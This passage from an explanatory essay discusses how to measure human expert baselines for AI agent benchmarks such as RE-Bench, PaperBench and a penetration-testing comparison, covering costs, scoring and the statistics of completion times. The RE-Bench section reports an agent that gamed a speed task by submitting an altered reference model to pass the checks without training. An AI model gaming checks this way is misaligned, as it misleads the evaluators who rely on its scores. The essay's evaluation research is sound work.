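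More experts will also drop out for reasons unrelated to the task. Suppose illness or an urgent job has a 2% chance of ending the attempt on any weekday. An expert who works full time on the task will get through a one-day attempt 98% of the time and a five-day attempt 90% of the time. An expert who can spare only ten hours a week needs four weeks for the same 40 hours, and will get through all 20 weekdays 67% of the time. World-class experts usually have other jobs, so many would need to spread the work over four weeks. At the start of each session, they would also have to remind themselves where they had got to, which adds active time that a full-time expert wouldn't need.

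Relying on people who have already proved dependable can limit the losses, but the results then represent fewer experts. *StoreBench* gave later assignments preferentially to people who had done well. Of the 15 people with at least one recorded attempt, 11 contributed to the 33 published results, and one of them supplied ten.

Long attempts also reveal faults in a task late, because some parts are used only after days of work. *StoreBench* corrected its handling of refunds and shipping while people were still doing the tasks, so the 33 published attempts used four versions of the software. *StoreBench* applied the same grading file to all of them, but people using different versions may have faced slightly different problems.

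A fault might appear at hour 30 of a 40-hour task. If four experts paid $150 an hour started together and all have to start again, the evaluator loses 120 hours of work and $18,000. Letting one expert finish before the other three start would limit the loss to 30 hours and $4,500, but it would add at least a week to the schedule. The expert who found the fault can't simply start again, because they now know how to do the first 30 hours of the task.

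### What 20 week-long tasks would cost

In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the time-horizon paper's authors put METR's spending on baselines at more than $150,000, excluding payments to task designers and the cost of supporting software. If all of the money went on attempts reported in the paper, METR spent more than $500 per successful attempt, of which there were 286. The author said good tasks are so expensive to create that METR made roughly the fewest that would give acceptable error bars.

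Week-long tasks would cost far more. A hypothetical suite of 20 tasks that each take an expert 40 hours would require 20 × 4 × 40 = 3,200 hours of work if four experts attempted each task. At $150 an hour, the attempts alone would cost $480,000. Those 3,200 hours are more than all the human work in the 2025 paper, for about a tenth as many attempts.

That budget has no allowance for failed attempts or faulty tasks. Suppose the evaluator also pays for one full trial of each task, and half of all attempts fail, after 20 hours on average. The evaluator then needs 160 attempts to get 80 successes. Suppose also that two tasks turn out to have serious faults after four experts have completed each one. The evaluator then has to time four new people on the corrected versions.

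| Hypothetical item | Calculation | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 20 × 4 × 40 | 3,200 | $480,000 |
| Trial runs | 20 × 40 | 800 | $120,000 |
| Failed attempts | 80 × 20 | 1,600 | $240,000 |
| Repeats of two faulty tasks | 2 × 4 × 40 | 320 | $48,000 |
| Total | | 5,920 | $888,000 |

The total is almost twice the original budget, and it leaves out bonuses, computing, task design and any failed attempts among the repeats. An evaluator with a fixed budget of $480,000 could afford only ten such tasks. Somebody also has to review the recordings. Watching 3,200 hours of successful attempts at four times normal speed would take 800 hours, so most evaluators would probably check samples and look closely only at suspicious stretches.

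Ten experts working full time would need about 15 weeks to work the 5,920 hours. If each could spare only ten hours a week, they would need more than a year.

### Whether experts may use AI

If AI tools are banned, task length is simply the time a person needs without AI help, but such a ban is becoming harder to enforce. *ABC-Bench* used screenshots taken by Upwork, a freelancing website, to check compliance, and also compared people's submissions with answers from AI models. This comparison can catch copying, but it will miss someone who asks a model to explain a method and then writes the answer themselves. It also becomes less useful as models improve, because correct answers from people and models may look the same.

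Over a week, the expert has many more chances to look something up on a phone, which screen recording doesn't capture. Experts can also get AI help without asking for it, because many search engines and code editors now show AI-written text automatically. A workable ban on AI help has to name these features, and the evaluator should provide an environment that turns off as many of them as possible.

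Even if experts fully comply with a ban on language models, their times may no longer be the ones evaluators want. *cyborg evals*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that most software engineers now depend on these models and would work much more slowly without them than engineers did before such tools existed. It illustrates this with a task that took eight hours in 2024 and now takes 20, but these figures don't come from an experiment. If the effect were that large, new tasks would look two and a half times as long as equivalent tasks in the older data, and agents that completed them would seem more capable than they are.

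Evaluators could test for this effect by giving some of the old eight-hour tasks to new baseliners of similar skill. If the new baseliners needed 12 hours on average, evaluators could divide their times on new tasks by 1.5 to put them roughly on the old scale. The correction would be less reliable for week-long tasks, because someone who is out of practice may speed up after a few days.

A ban on AI can also distort the data by making people less likely to finish tasks. In the experiment that METR reported in February, besides the developers who refused to take part or held back tasks, some participants were less likely to finish a task when METR's random draw forbade AI on it. One finished none of those tasks. If people mostly abandon the tasks that would take longest by hand, the remaining times without AI will be too short.

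These gaps made the experiment's main result hard to interpret. In an earlier experiment, with data from February to June 2025, METR had found that developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). In the new one, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI (38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were often missing.

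Allowing AI would solve the recruitment problem but make time harder to define. Some of METR's developers worked on something else while an agent was running, then had trouble saying how long the original task had taken them. Developers also reported that the quality of their work, such as how many tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. Times with and without AI may therefore describe different pieces of work unless all attempts have to meet the same success threshold.

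METR tried a different design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud published on November 30, 2026. Every participant tried to shorten the running time of the same script, which fine-tuned (further trained) an existing AI model. METR randomly assigned each person one of two AI models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active human time. Participants therefore couldn't hold back unsuitable tasks, and none had to work without AI.

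People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 active hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The ratio of those times gives METR's estimate of a 1.8-fold speed-up. Both groups used AI, so the estimate doesn't show how long the task would take an expert without it. It also doesn't mean that the Fable 5 group's scripts ran 1.8 times as fast.

The size of the speed-up also depends on how quickly people's results improve over the eight hours. If the Opus 4.6 group had made nearly all of its progress in the first five hours, a group only slightly ahead could have matched the final Opus 4.6 result hours earlier, and a small difference in performance would have looked like a large time difference. The pilot shows that evaluators can use scores recorded at different times to compare how long groups take, but a single task is little evidence of how much the newer model speeds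 up research in general.

Times with AI also go out of date as soon as a better model appears, whereas evaluators can compare every later agent with the same unaided human time. Another LessWrong essay, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes measuring people with the latest AI on a fixed set of tasks whenever a new model comes out. For 50 tasks that take an assisted person about an hour each, it estimates a cost of about $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times that with experts in a valuable field such as AI research. Week-long tasks would be much more expensive. If AI halved the experts' time on the hypothetical suite of 20 tasks, 80 successful attempts would still take 1,600 hours and cost $240,000 for each new model.

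## Fixed time, measured score: how far experts get in a set number of hours

The budget for 20 week-long tasks was hard to predict because nobody knew how long each attempt would last or whether it would succeed. An evaluator can remove much of that uncertainty by fixing the number of hours per attempt, as programming contests and METR's RE-Bench do.

The evaluator chooses the number of hours, asks each expert for the best result they can get in that time, converts the results to a common scale, and plots them against the hours worked. The problem must allow gradual improvement. If it has a single right answer, most experts may have no result at the deadline, and if it is too easy, several may reach the best possible result well before then. Neev Parikh of METR describes this trade-off in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview recorded in December 2024 for the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.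 METR wanted problems where people could make some progress quickly but still have room to improve after eight hours.

### Putting different results on one scale

One problem may measure success in seconds and another in percentage points, so evaluators can't average the raw results. They first have to normalise them, which means converting them to a shared scale. METR uses two fixed points for each problem. Every expert receives a starting solution, which works but leaves obvious room for improvement, and handing it back unchanged earns 0. The person who designed the problem also writes a reference solution, which earns 1. All other results fall on a straight line through these two points:

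score = (m − m_start) / (m_ref − m_start)

Here m is the expert's result, m_start is the starting solution's result, and m_ref is the reference solution's result. Suppose the task is to train a small language model to answer questions, and the measure is how often its answers beat those of a fixed comparison model. The starting model wins 10% of the time, the reference model 60%, and the expert's model 45%. The expert's score is (45 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 0.7. Scores can exceed 1, so a model that won 70% of the time would score 1.2. The formula also works when lower numbers are better, because both differences are then negative.

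The score depends on the scale the evaluator uses. Suppose a script takes 400 seconds to run at first, the reference solution takes 100, and the expert's version takes 200. Measured in seconds, the expert saved 200 of the 300 seconds that the reference solution saved, for a score of about 0.67. If the evaluator uses the logarithm of the running time, which treats every halving equally, the expert scores 0.5 for halving the time once when the reference solution halved it twice. Both scales are defensible, but a claim that one group scored twice as high as another may depend on which one the evaluator chose.

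The score is also a poor guide to how much of the work someone has done. METR deliberately included easy early gains, so moving from 0 to 0.2 usually takes less effort than moving from 0.8 to 1. Parikh says designers tried hard for a few days, perhaps a week, to solve their own problems, so a score of 1 is a strong result, though some experts scored higher.

### Eight hours on RE-Bench

*RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, reports 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 machine learning experts at seven problems, which METR calls environments. METR found the experts through its contacts, graduate programmes and its hiring process.

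| Environment | What the expert has to do | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster without changing what it does | Running time |
| Optimize a kernel | Write fast low-level code for a graphics chip | Running time |
| Fix embedding | Repair a language model whose internal table of words is corrupted | Prediction error |
| Scaling law experiment | Predict the best settings for a large model by training only much smaller ones | Prediction error |
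| Restricted architecture | Build a language model without common operations such as division | Prediction error |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Train a small model to answer questions better | Win rate |
| Scaffolding for Rust CodeContest | Get an older AI model to solve programming contest problems | Success on the problems |

Experts and agents had the same computing resources, with up to six powerful graphics chips depending on the environment. Experts could also use AI tools.

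Of the 71 eight-hour attempts by qualified people, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference solution, which had taken its designer several days. That is roughly 13 attempts with no measurable improvement, 41 that landed between the starting and reference solutions, and 17 that did at least as well as the reference.

Differences in skill explain only part of that spread. Some environments may be harder than others, and with about ten attempts at each, one unlucky choice of method can noticeably change the average. METR also matched people to environments that suited their experience, and most people attempted only one. A high score could therefore come from a strong expert, an easy environment or a good match, and the data can't fully separate these. Parikh thinks the best people in the world would do substantially better than METR's experts. METR's experts with the strongest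 results generally came from professional contacts, including people with experience at leading AI labs.

The experts made little progress in the first two hours, which they spent reading the code and looking up methods. Their scores then rose quickly. The agents of 2024 made quick progress at first and then slowed. They often had a first solution running within minutes and tested new ones more than ten times as fast as the experts, but then tended to repeat the same failing approach.

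Whether agents or experts scored higher therefore depended on the number of hours allowed. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. The two-hour comparison probably makes the experts look worse than they are, because METR took their two-hour scores from eight-hour attempts. Someone who knows they have eight hours can spend the first few reading. If METR had told the same people to stop after two hours, many would probably have started changing the code much sooner.

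### Why four short attempts are not one long attempt

Wijk and colleagues also report that the experts scored twice as high as the top agent when both had 32 hours in total. Each score is the highest among k separate attempts, known as best-of-k. For the experts, this was the best of four eight-hour attempts by four different people. For the agents, it could be the best of 64 half-hour runs or of 16 two-hour runs. Parikh says Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with half-hour runs and o1-preview with two-hour runs.

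METR calculated the score by drawing many random groups of k attempts and averaging the highest score from each group. Suppose six experts score 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2 after eight hours each.

| Total hours | Attempts per group | Average of the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 32 | 4 | 1.05 |

The average doubles between 8 and 32 hours even though nobody worked longer than eight. All of the increase comes from differences between attempts. If all six experts had scored 0.53, the best of four attempts would also be 0.53. The human results in RE-Bench beyond eight hours therefore reflect how much the attempts varied and are not evidence of what one expert would gain from three more days.

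One person working for four days would keep the code from the first day and remember which ideas had failed. That person would probably beat the best of four people who each started from nothing, if the problem rewards accumulated work. When the problem depends on a single clever idea, four people may be more likely to find it than one person committed to the wrong approach.

The same reasoning applies to agents. If an agent has a 5% chance of finding the right trick in any half-hour run, the chance that at least one of 16 runs finds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. But if the solution needs five hours of connected work, no number of half-hour runs will produce it. Parikh says the 2024 agents did much better with 16 fresh half-hour runs than with one eight-hour run. This suggests they were good at finding quick improvements but bad at building on them.

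Best-of-k is a realistic way to use an agent only when someone can tell which attempt is best and each attempt can start from scratch. In most RE-Bench environments, people and agents could check their score as they worked, but few real projects have such an exact measure. Starting over is easy with a copy of some code but not with a change to a bank's live payment system.

The user also has to pay for every attempt, including the ones they throw away. The Cognitive Revolution puts the average cost of an agent's language model over eight hours at $123, about a fifteenth of what METR paid an expert. Repeated attempts cost more than this figure suggests, because agents used the same expensive chips as experts, and 64 hours of agent runs needed eight times as much chip time as one expert's attempt.

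Picking the highest score also favours runs that cheat. In the environment where agents had to speed up a fine-tuning script, one agent skipped the training and submitted an altered copy of the reference model, so that its output would pass the checks with no training time. If 5% of runs cheated in a way the evaluator missed, about 56% of groups of 16 would contain at least one such run, and its score could easily become the group's result.

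### Turning a score into an eight-hour task

The time-horizon formula requires a task length in hours and a record of successes and failures, but RE-Bench provides neither directly. Kwa and colleagues therefore assigned every environment a length of eight hours and set each one's success threshold at the average score of human attempts that lasted seven to nine hours.

This method treats "reach the score that experts average after eight hours" as a task that takes an expert eight hours, but a typical expert may need more or less time. Suppose eight experts score 0, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.6. The average is 0.5, but only three of the eight reached it. The other five would have needed more time, so the typical expert takes longer than the eight hours assigned to the task.

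Kwa and colleagues' method for HCAST, in which experts work towards a target score, could give a shorter length for the same task. Suppose the three successful experts first reached 0.5 after 3, 5 and 8 hours. The HCAST method uses only the times of successful attempts, and their geometric mean is about 4.9 hours, so this would be a five-hour task. The same task, with the same people and threshold, could therefore be assigned a length of eight hours or five depending on the method, and the time-horizon paper puts lengths from both methods on one axis.

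The eight-hour length also relies on experts still making progress near the end. If most experts reach their final score after five hours and then try things that don't help, the threshold represents about five hours of useful work. The average excludes attempts shorter than seven hours, whether the expert gave up in frustration or stopped because they were satisfied.

Expert quality affects this design differently from one with a fixed target. If METR had hired better experts, the environments would still be eight-hour tasks, but the thresholds would be higher and fewer agents would pass. With a fixed target, better experts would finish sooner, so the task would be rated as shorter. Either change lowers an agent's estimated time horizon. But a reader who sees only "eight hours" can't tell how good the experts were, because their skill is reflected only in the threshold.

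Agents now pass these thresholds almost every time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives success rates calculated from METR's public records.

| Agent's model | Success rate on RE-Bench |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

The first two models are the ones that came close to the experts over eight hours in the 2024 comparison. The success rates here count every run separately, so these models' low rates suggest how much best-of-k had helped them in that comparison. The setups may have differed in other ways too, so best-of-k may not explain the whole gap.

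Opus 4.6 scores 97%, so the test can no longer separate it from the stronger models that have followed. The test also can't show whether those models match the best experts, because Kwa and colleagues' pass-or-fail scoring counts both an agent that just reaches the average and one that doubles the best human score as successes. METR's original scale could distinguish the two because it has no upper limit.

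### PhDs who spent weeks replicating papers

Evaluators can measure how experts do over several days by paying them to work that long. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) did this on a small scale at OpenAI for *PaperBench*, a benchmark that asks an agent to replicate a machine learning paper from scratch. The agent must write the code, run the experiments and reproduce the results without looking at the original authors' code. The researchers expected each of the 20 papers to take a human expert at least several days.

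For each paper, they worked with one of its authors to write a detailed marking scheme, which divides the replication into small requirements that a submission either meets or doesn't. The 20 papers have 8,316 requirements in total. Each requirement has a weight, and the score is the weighted share that the submission meets. Partial work therefore earns credit, as in RE-Bench, but the people and agents doing the work can't see the marking scheme or check their score.

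Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning, after checking their CVs and giving them a technical test. They chose four papers, collected three attempts at each, and assigned each participant the papers that person felt most confident about. Participants worked part-time for up to four weeks, could use AI assistants, and recorded their hours on a timesheet.

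After one week, Starace and colleagues graded the three attempts at each paper and let only the leader continue. This saves a lot of expert time. If each person had worked 12 hours in the first week, taking one of them to 48 hours would require 72 hours in total, instead of 144 for all three. But the leader after one week might not have led after four. The design could drop someone who spent the first week understanding the paper and would later have overtaken a colleague who started coding immediately.

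On the three papers with a 48-hour attempt, the leaders averaged 41.4%. An agent built on OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, scored 26.6%. The agent was ahead at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours. The human results are better evidence than RE-Bench's 32-hour comparison that experts keep improving over a long attempt, because each comes from one person building on their own work.

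The size of the gap is less reliable. Starace and colleagues chose the best of three people for each paper but plotted o1's results as an average over three runs, which favours the people. The 48 hours also include time when a participant's computer ran experiments unattended, even overnight, so participants worked fewer than 48 hours, by an amount that probably differed from paper to paper.

Most of the credit in the 41.4% score came from the early stages of a replication. By weight, people met 72.4% of the requirements for writing correct code, but only 20.4% of those for running it successfully and 8.9% of those for matching the published results. The score is therefore not the share of each paper's findings that they replicated. Someone who had written nearly all the code might still have had days of running experiments and fixing faults ahead of them.

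Starace and colleagues also found that a human expert could need tens of hours to grade one attempt, and plotting scores against time means grading the same attempt at several points. They built an automated judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini, which cost about $66 per submission. On a test set that people had already graded, its F1 score was 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A benchmark with a built-in measure such as running time doesn't need this kind of grading, but it can cover only work that a program can score.

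### Ten professionals testing one network

RE-Bench and PaperBench both give people a problem with a known solution. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed time for work that has no natural end. Lin and colleagues hired ten penetration testers, who look for security weaknesses in an organisation's systems with its permission, to test a large university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They paid each tester a flat $2,000, asked for at least ten hours of work, and gave them access for four days.

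There was no reference solution, because nobody knew how many weaknesses the network contained. Lin and colleagues instead added up points for each genuine weakness a person reported:

total score = sum of (difficulty + severity) over all valid findings

Each finding earned points for severity, from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical weakness, plus points for difficulty. Difficulty depended on how much skill it took to find the weakness and show that it was real. A critical finding with 6 points for difficulty was worth 14, the same as a low-severity finding (2 points) with 12 for difficulty.

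Lin and colleagues ran several AI agents on the same network, including two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS, which coordinates a team of AI models. The table shows part of the ranking.

| Participant | Valid findings | Severity | Difficulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional 1 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Professional 2 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
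| Professional 4 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Professional 7 | 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |

The best professional scored more than four times as high as the weakest, although all ten had relevant credentials or experience. ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten with its stronger set of models, which cost $59 an hour to run, and five with the cheaper set, which cost about $18 an hour. The professionals' flat fee works out at $200 an hour for someone who worked exactly ten hours. But 18% of the stronger version's reports were invalid, while Lin and colleagues counted no invalid reports from eight of the ten professionals.

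The ranking depends partly on the scoring rule. Lin and colleagues told participants to work as they would for a client and to prioritize severe weaknesses, but the score also rewarded technical difficulty. If it had counted only severity, Professional 4 would have come first and Professional 1 fourth, with the stronger version of ARTEMIS still second. People can aim for the highest score only if they know what earns points, so evaluators who fix the time should also explain the scoring rule to participants.

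The ten-hour limit was also loose. Professional 1 had done significant preparatory work on the network before getting access to the official machine. Some participants started automated scans and came back later for the results, and the time people spent actively typing didn't correlate with how well they did. Lin and colleagues let ARTEMIS run for 16 hours but counted only what it found in the first ten.

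Lin and colleagues note that most real penetration tests last one or two weeks. Their participants were still reporting new weaknesses near the end of their time, so a longer test might have changed the ranking. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and allowed some actions they would normally have blocked. With ten people and one network, the sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests. The result is good evidence that an agent could compete with working professionals over ten hours, but weak evidence of how it would compare over two weeks.

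Penetration testers can also pool their reports, whereas when four RE-Bench experts each speed up the same program, only one program is worth keeping. Together, the ten testers found 49 different weaknesses, while no individual found more than 13. A client who could afford 100 hours of work might therefore learn more from ten people working ten hours each than from one person working 100, and a best-of-ten score would hide this advantage.

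### What a score at the deadline leaves out

Fixing the time gives evaluators data from every attempt. All 71 RE-Bench attempts produced usable scores, from about 568 hours of work, and METR could estimate those hours before anyone started. If METR had instead measured how long people took to match the reference solution, with an eight-hour limit, about 17 attempts would have produced a time. The other 54 or so would have shown only that the person needed longer than eight hours. A score also separates someone who nearly matched the reference solution from someone who achieved nothing. And if everyone works the same hours, people have no reason to abandon a hard problem for an easier one.

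As with contest results, though, the evaluator doesn't learn when anyone would have finished. Suppose two experts both score 0.4 after eight hours. One has improved by a steady 0.05 an hour and would reach 1 after 20 hours at that pace. The other reached 0.4 after three hours and hasn't improved since. The evaluator can see this difference by plotting their scores over time, but can't tell from the plot whether, with more time, the first expert would also get stuck or the second would start improving again.

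Some work may have no endpoint to predict. Nobody can say when a penetration tester has found every weakness in a network. Even a PaperBench score of 100% is a doubtful endpoint, since Starace and colleagues don't expect the original authors' code to reach it.

Evaluators can't derive a 40-hour task length from eight-hour results by adding up attempts or extending a curve. They can pay people to work for 40 hours and use the average score as the threshold, but then the task length is 40 hours because they chose that number. To find out whether an expert needs 20 hours or 80 to reach a particular result, they have to set the result in advance and let people keep working.

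## Fixed target, measured time: averaging a few experts who differ widely

Suppose four experts work towards the same fixed target and finish in 10, 16, 30 and 70 active hours. Their work is equally good, but the slowest expert took seven times as long as the fastest. An evaluator who needs a single task length could justify anything from 10 to 31.5 hours, depending on what the figure is for.

### Why completion times are skewed

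Completion times can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, so they tend to be skewed, with most attempts bunched at the low end and a long tail of slow ones. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, found this skew in data from 61 software engineering tasks, for every kind of work except reviewing code or documents for defects.

The tail also grows because delays tend to multiply rather than add. Suppose a task typically takes 24 hours, and three things affect an expert's time: whether they know the main tool, whether their first approach works, and whether they hit a stubborn bug. Each is equally likely to multiply or divide the time by 1.5. If all three go well, the expert finishes in about 7 hours, and if all three go badly, they need 81. These two outcomes are equally likely, but the bad one adds 57 hours to the typical time while the good one saves only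 17.

Taking logarithms removes the imbalance, because equal ratios become equal distances. On a log scale, 7 and 81 hours are about equally far from 24. Kwa and colleagues found that their baseliners' times were roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the times roughly followed a bell curve.

The lognormal curve doesn't fit exactly. In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, Jørgensen compared six types of curve on data from 21 programming tasks, defining productivity as one divided by the time taken. The lognormal fitted best for ten tasks. For ten others, a curve with fewer extremely fast people fitted best. The difference has little effect on an average but could greatly affect a claim about the very best people.

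### Four ways to summarise four times

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (10 + 16 + 30 + 70) / 4 | 31.5 hours | How many hours does an attempt use on average? |
| Median | Midpoint of 16 and 30 | 23 hours | How long does it take for half the experts to finish? |
| Geometric mean | (10 × 16 × 30 × 70)^(1/4) | about 24 hours | What is a typical time, if taking twice as long counts the same as taking half as long? |
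| Fastest time | Smallest of the four | 10 hours | How quickly did anyone in this group finish? |

Someone who has to pay for the work needs the arithmetic mean. A hundred attempts like these would take 3,150 hours, but a manager who budgeted 24 hours for each would have set aside only 2,400.

The median is the least sensitive to one very slow expert. If the slowest expert had taken 200 hours instead of 70, the arithmetic mean would double to 64 hours and the geometric mean would rise to 31, but the median would stay at 23. With only four experts, though, the median depends entirely on the two in the middle.

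The geometric mean suits the time-horizon formula, which uses the logarithm of task length. Kwa and colleagues also chose it because it predicted agents' success better than the arithmetic mean. METR estimates that switching to the arithmetic mean would make its average times about 25% longer. The times in the example span a sevenfold range, so who attempts the task can matter much more than which average the evaluator picks.

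A single figure can also hide two different groups. In one experiment with 27 people, Prechelt saw what might be two peaks in the times and suggested that people had used two different methods. If the experts who took 10 and 16 hours found a shortcut and the other two did not, 24 hours is not a typical time for either method. In *Mastering Variation in Human Studies*, Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues warn that averaging over people or tasks can lead to false conclusions, and recommend analysing individual results as well. A report on a task with four attempts can list all four times in one line.

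### How uncertain an average of four is

The geometric mean of 24 hours comes from these four people, and another four would have given a different figure. To estimate how different, the evaluator can calculate a 95% confidence interval on the log scale:

log g ± t × s / √n

Here g is the geometric mean, n is the number of experts, and s is the standard deviation of the logarithms, which measures how widely the experts differ. The multiplier t accounts for estimating s from a small sample.

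The natural logarithms of the four times are 2.30, 2.77, 3.40 and 4.25. Their mean is 3.18, which converts back to 24 hours, and their standard deviation is 0.84. Dividing 0.84 by √4 gives 0.42. The multiplier for four people is also 3.18, by coincidence, so the interval extends 1.34 on either side of the mean. In hours, it runs from about 6 to 92.

The task's typical time could therefore be less than one working day or more than two working weeks. Even this wide interval depends on the times being lognormal and the four people being a random sample of the experts the evaluator cares about. If all four came from one unusually strong team, the true typical time could easily lie outside the interval.

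With 16 experts and the same spread, the interval would narrow to a factor of about 1.6 in each direction, or 15 to 38 hours. Measuring one task this way would take about 500 hours of expert time. If only the two experts who took 16 and 30 hours had done the task, the interval would run from 24 minutes to almost 1,200 hours, because two measurements give very little information about the spread.

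A METR task usually gets about four attempts, including those that fail, according to Fithian. An evaluator can get narrower intervals by assuming that experts differ by about the same factor on every task and estimating that factor from all tasks together. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) did this with every task that had several successful attempts and got a log standard deviation of 0.78. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's estimated true length.

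Using that figure instead of the four experts' own spread narrows the interval for the invented task to between 11 and 52 hours. The narrower interval is justified only if the spread on this task is typical. The spread varied a lot across Jørgensen's tasks. On one, a developer at the 90th percentile was 6.5 times as productive as one at the 10th, and on another only 1.3 times. The task with the smallest difference was also the hardest. Only 15 of 100 developers completed it acceptably, so the comparison included only people good enough to finish.

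### How much programmers differ

The best-known evidence comes from a 1968 paper by Sackman, Erikson and Grant, *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, which reported an experiment with 12 programmers who averaged seven years' experience. Each wrote two programs, one to interpret algebraic equations and one to find the path through a maze. They debugged one program with direct access to the computer, and the other by handing in requests and waiting two hours for the results. Debugging ended when the program processed a standard set of test inputs without errors, so everyone worked towards the same target.

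On the algebra program, the slowest person spent 170 hours debugging and the fastest spent 6. This 28-to-1 ratio became famous as a measure of how much programmers differ.

Prechelt showed that it also measures other things. It mixes people who had direct access with people who had to wait, and the largest ratio within either group was 14 to 1. Three of the 12 also ignored the recommended programming language and used assembly, which is much closer to the machine's instructions. Two of them were the slowest of all, and without the assembly programmers the largest ratio falls to 9.5 to 1.

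Prechelt also objected to comparing the slowest person with the fastest, because that ratio grows as more people take part. A steadier measure is the 75th percentile of the times divided by the 25th, which compares a typical member of the slower half with a typical member of the faster half. Across the 61 tasks, which 614 people had attempted, this ratio was usually about 2. It was 1.9 in a 1984 field study by DeMarco and Lister, in which 166 professionals from 35 organisations did the same task.

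Most of the people in Prechelt's data were students, and many of the experiments let participants save time by doing worse work. Jørgensen's data come closer to what evaluators of AI agents need. In three of the four data sets, developers had to correct any solution that wasn't good enough, so their times measure how long acceptable work took. One of these covers a small web project that took 16 professionals an average of 41 hours each. All 16 had satisfied previous clients and passed a trial task.

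The table puts these results on one scale. Where a source gives only percentiles or only a standard deviation, the other figure is calculated from it, assuming lognormal times.

| Data | Work | Log standard deviation | Slower half to faster half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jørgensen, 20 experienced professionals | 5 tasks of 4 to 12 hours | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| Prechelt, 614 people | 61 tasks | about 0.5 | about 2 |
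| Jørgensen, 494 people on a training course | 10 tasks of 3 to 7 hours | 0.59 | 2.2 |
| Jørgensen, 16 selected professionals | 1 project of 41 hours | 0.5 to 0.7 | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| METR's baseliners | Agent tasks, mostly under 8 hours | 0.78 | 2.9 |
| The invented example | 1 task | 0.84 | 3.1 |

METR's baseliners differed more from one another than most of the programmers in the older studies did. One likely reason is that METR's tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and security, and some people worked outside their specialities. The invented example is a little more spread out than METR's data but not unrealistic.

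Researchers still disagree about how much better the best programmers are than others. In *What Does 10x Mean?*, McConnell calls a tenfold difference between programmers with equal experience one of the most replicated results in the field. Work by Bill Nichols of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute challenges the idea that some programmers are inherently so much better (SEI Podcasts, 2020).

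Part of the disagreement arises because the two sides compare different people. Jørgensen's 494 developers, drawn from Nichols's data, had a log standard deviation of 0.59. With that spread, the slowest person would typically take about 7 times as long as the fastest in a group of 12, and about 19 times as long in a group of 100. Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) makes the same point with another of Prechelt's experiments. People who wrote a program in Java took from 3.8 to 63 hours, a ratio of 17, but the slower half took only 2.55 times as long as the faster half.

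It is uncertain how much experts' times ordinarily differ on tasks that last several days. Jørgensen links greater complexity to larger differences, and the 41-hour project had one of the widest spreads in the data even though its developers had been carefully chosen. Jørgensen also describes an earlier study in which one developer built a good web system in under a week while others spent weeks or months on it. Prechelt found no sign that differences grow with task length, though most of the tasks studied took well under a week. METR saw no clear trend either, but had human times for very few of its long tasks.

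### Skill, luck and suitability

An expert who finishes in 10 hours may be unusually good, or may have guessed right on the first morning. One attempt per person at one task can't separate these explanations. Evaluators can begin to separate them when the same people do several tasks, using the equation introduced earlier for comparing people who do different tasks:

log t = task + person + noise

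A positive person effect now means slower work, and noise covers luck and everything else.

Jørgensen fitted a model of this kind to two data sets in which everyone had done every task. Among the 494 developers, lasting differences between people had a variance of 0.22 and the noise had a variance of 0.13, so noise made up 37% of the variation that remained after allowing for the tasks. Among the 20 experienced professionals, it made up 36%.

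Jørgensen then reduces the average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) by 36%, from 0.55 to 0.35, to estimate how much developers really differ. This reduction is too large, because the 36% is a share of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Removing it should reduce the standard deviation by only 20%, which would lower the coefficient of variation to about 0.44. Most of the observed difference between developers persists from one task to the next.

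Luck still makes a single fast time misleading. Given the variances from the larger group, someone who finishes one task in half the typical time should take about 65% of the typical time on the next. The expert who took 10 hours in the example should need about 14 on another task of the same length.

The noise also includes how well a task suits a particular person. A developer who is average overall may be very fast at database work, but with one attempt at each task, the model can't separate that strength from luck. Giving the developer a second, closely matched database task would help, since expertise should carry over to it more reliably than luck. The second task has to be different because the developer would remember the solution to the first.

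### What shared experts add

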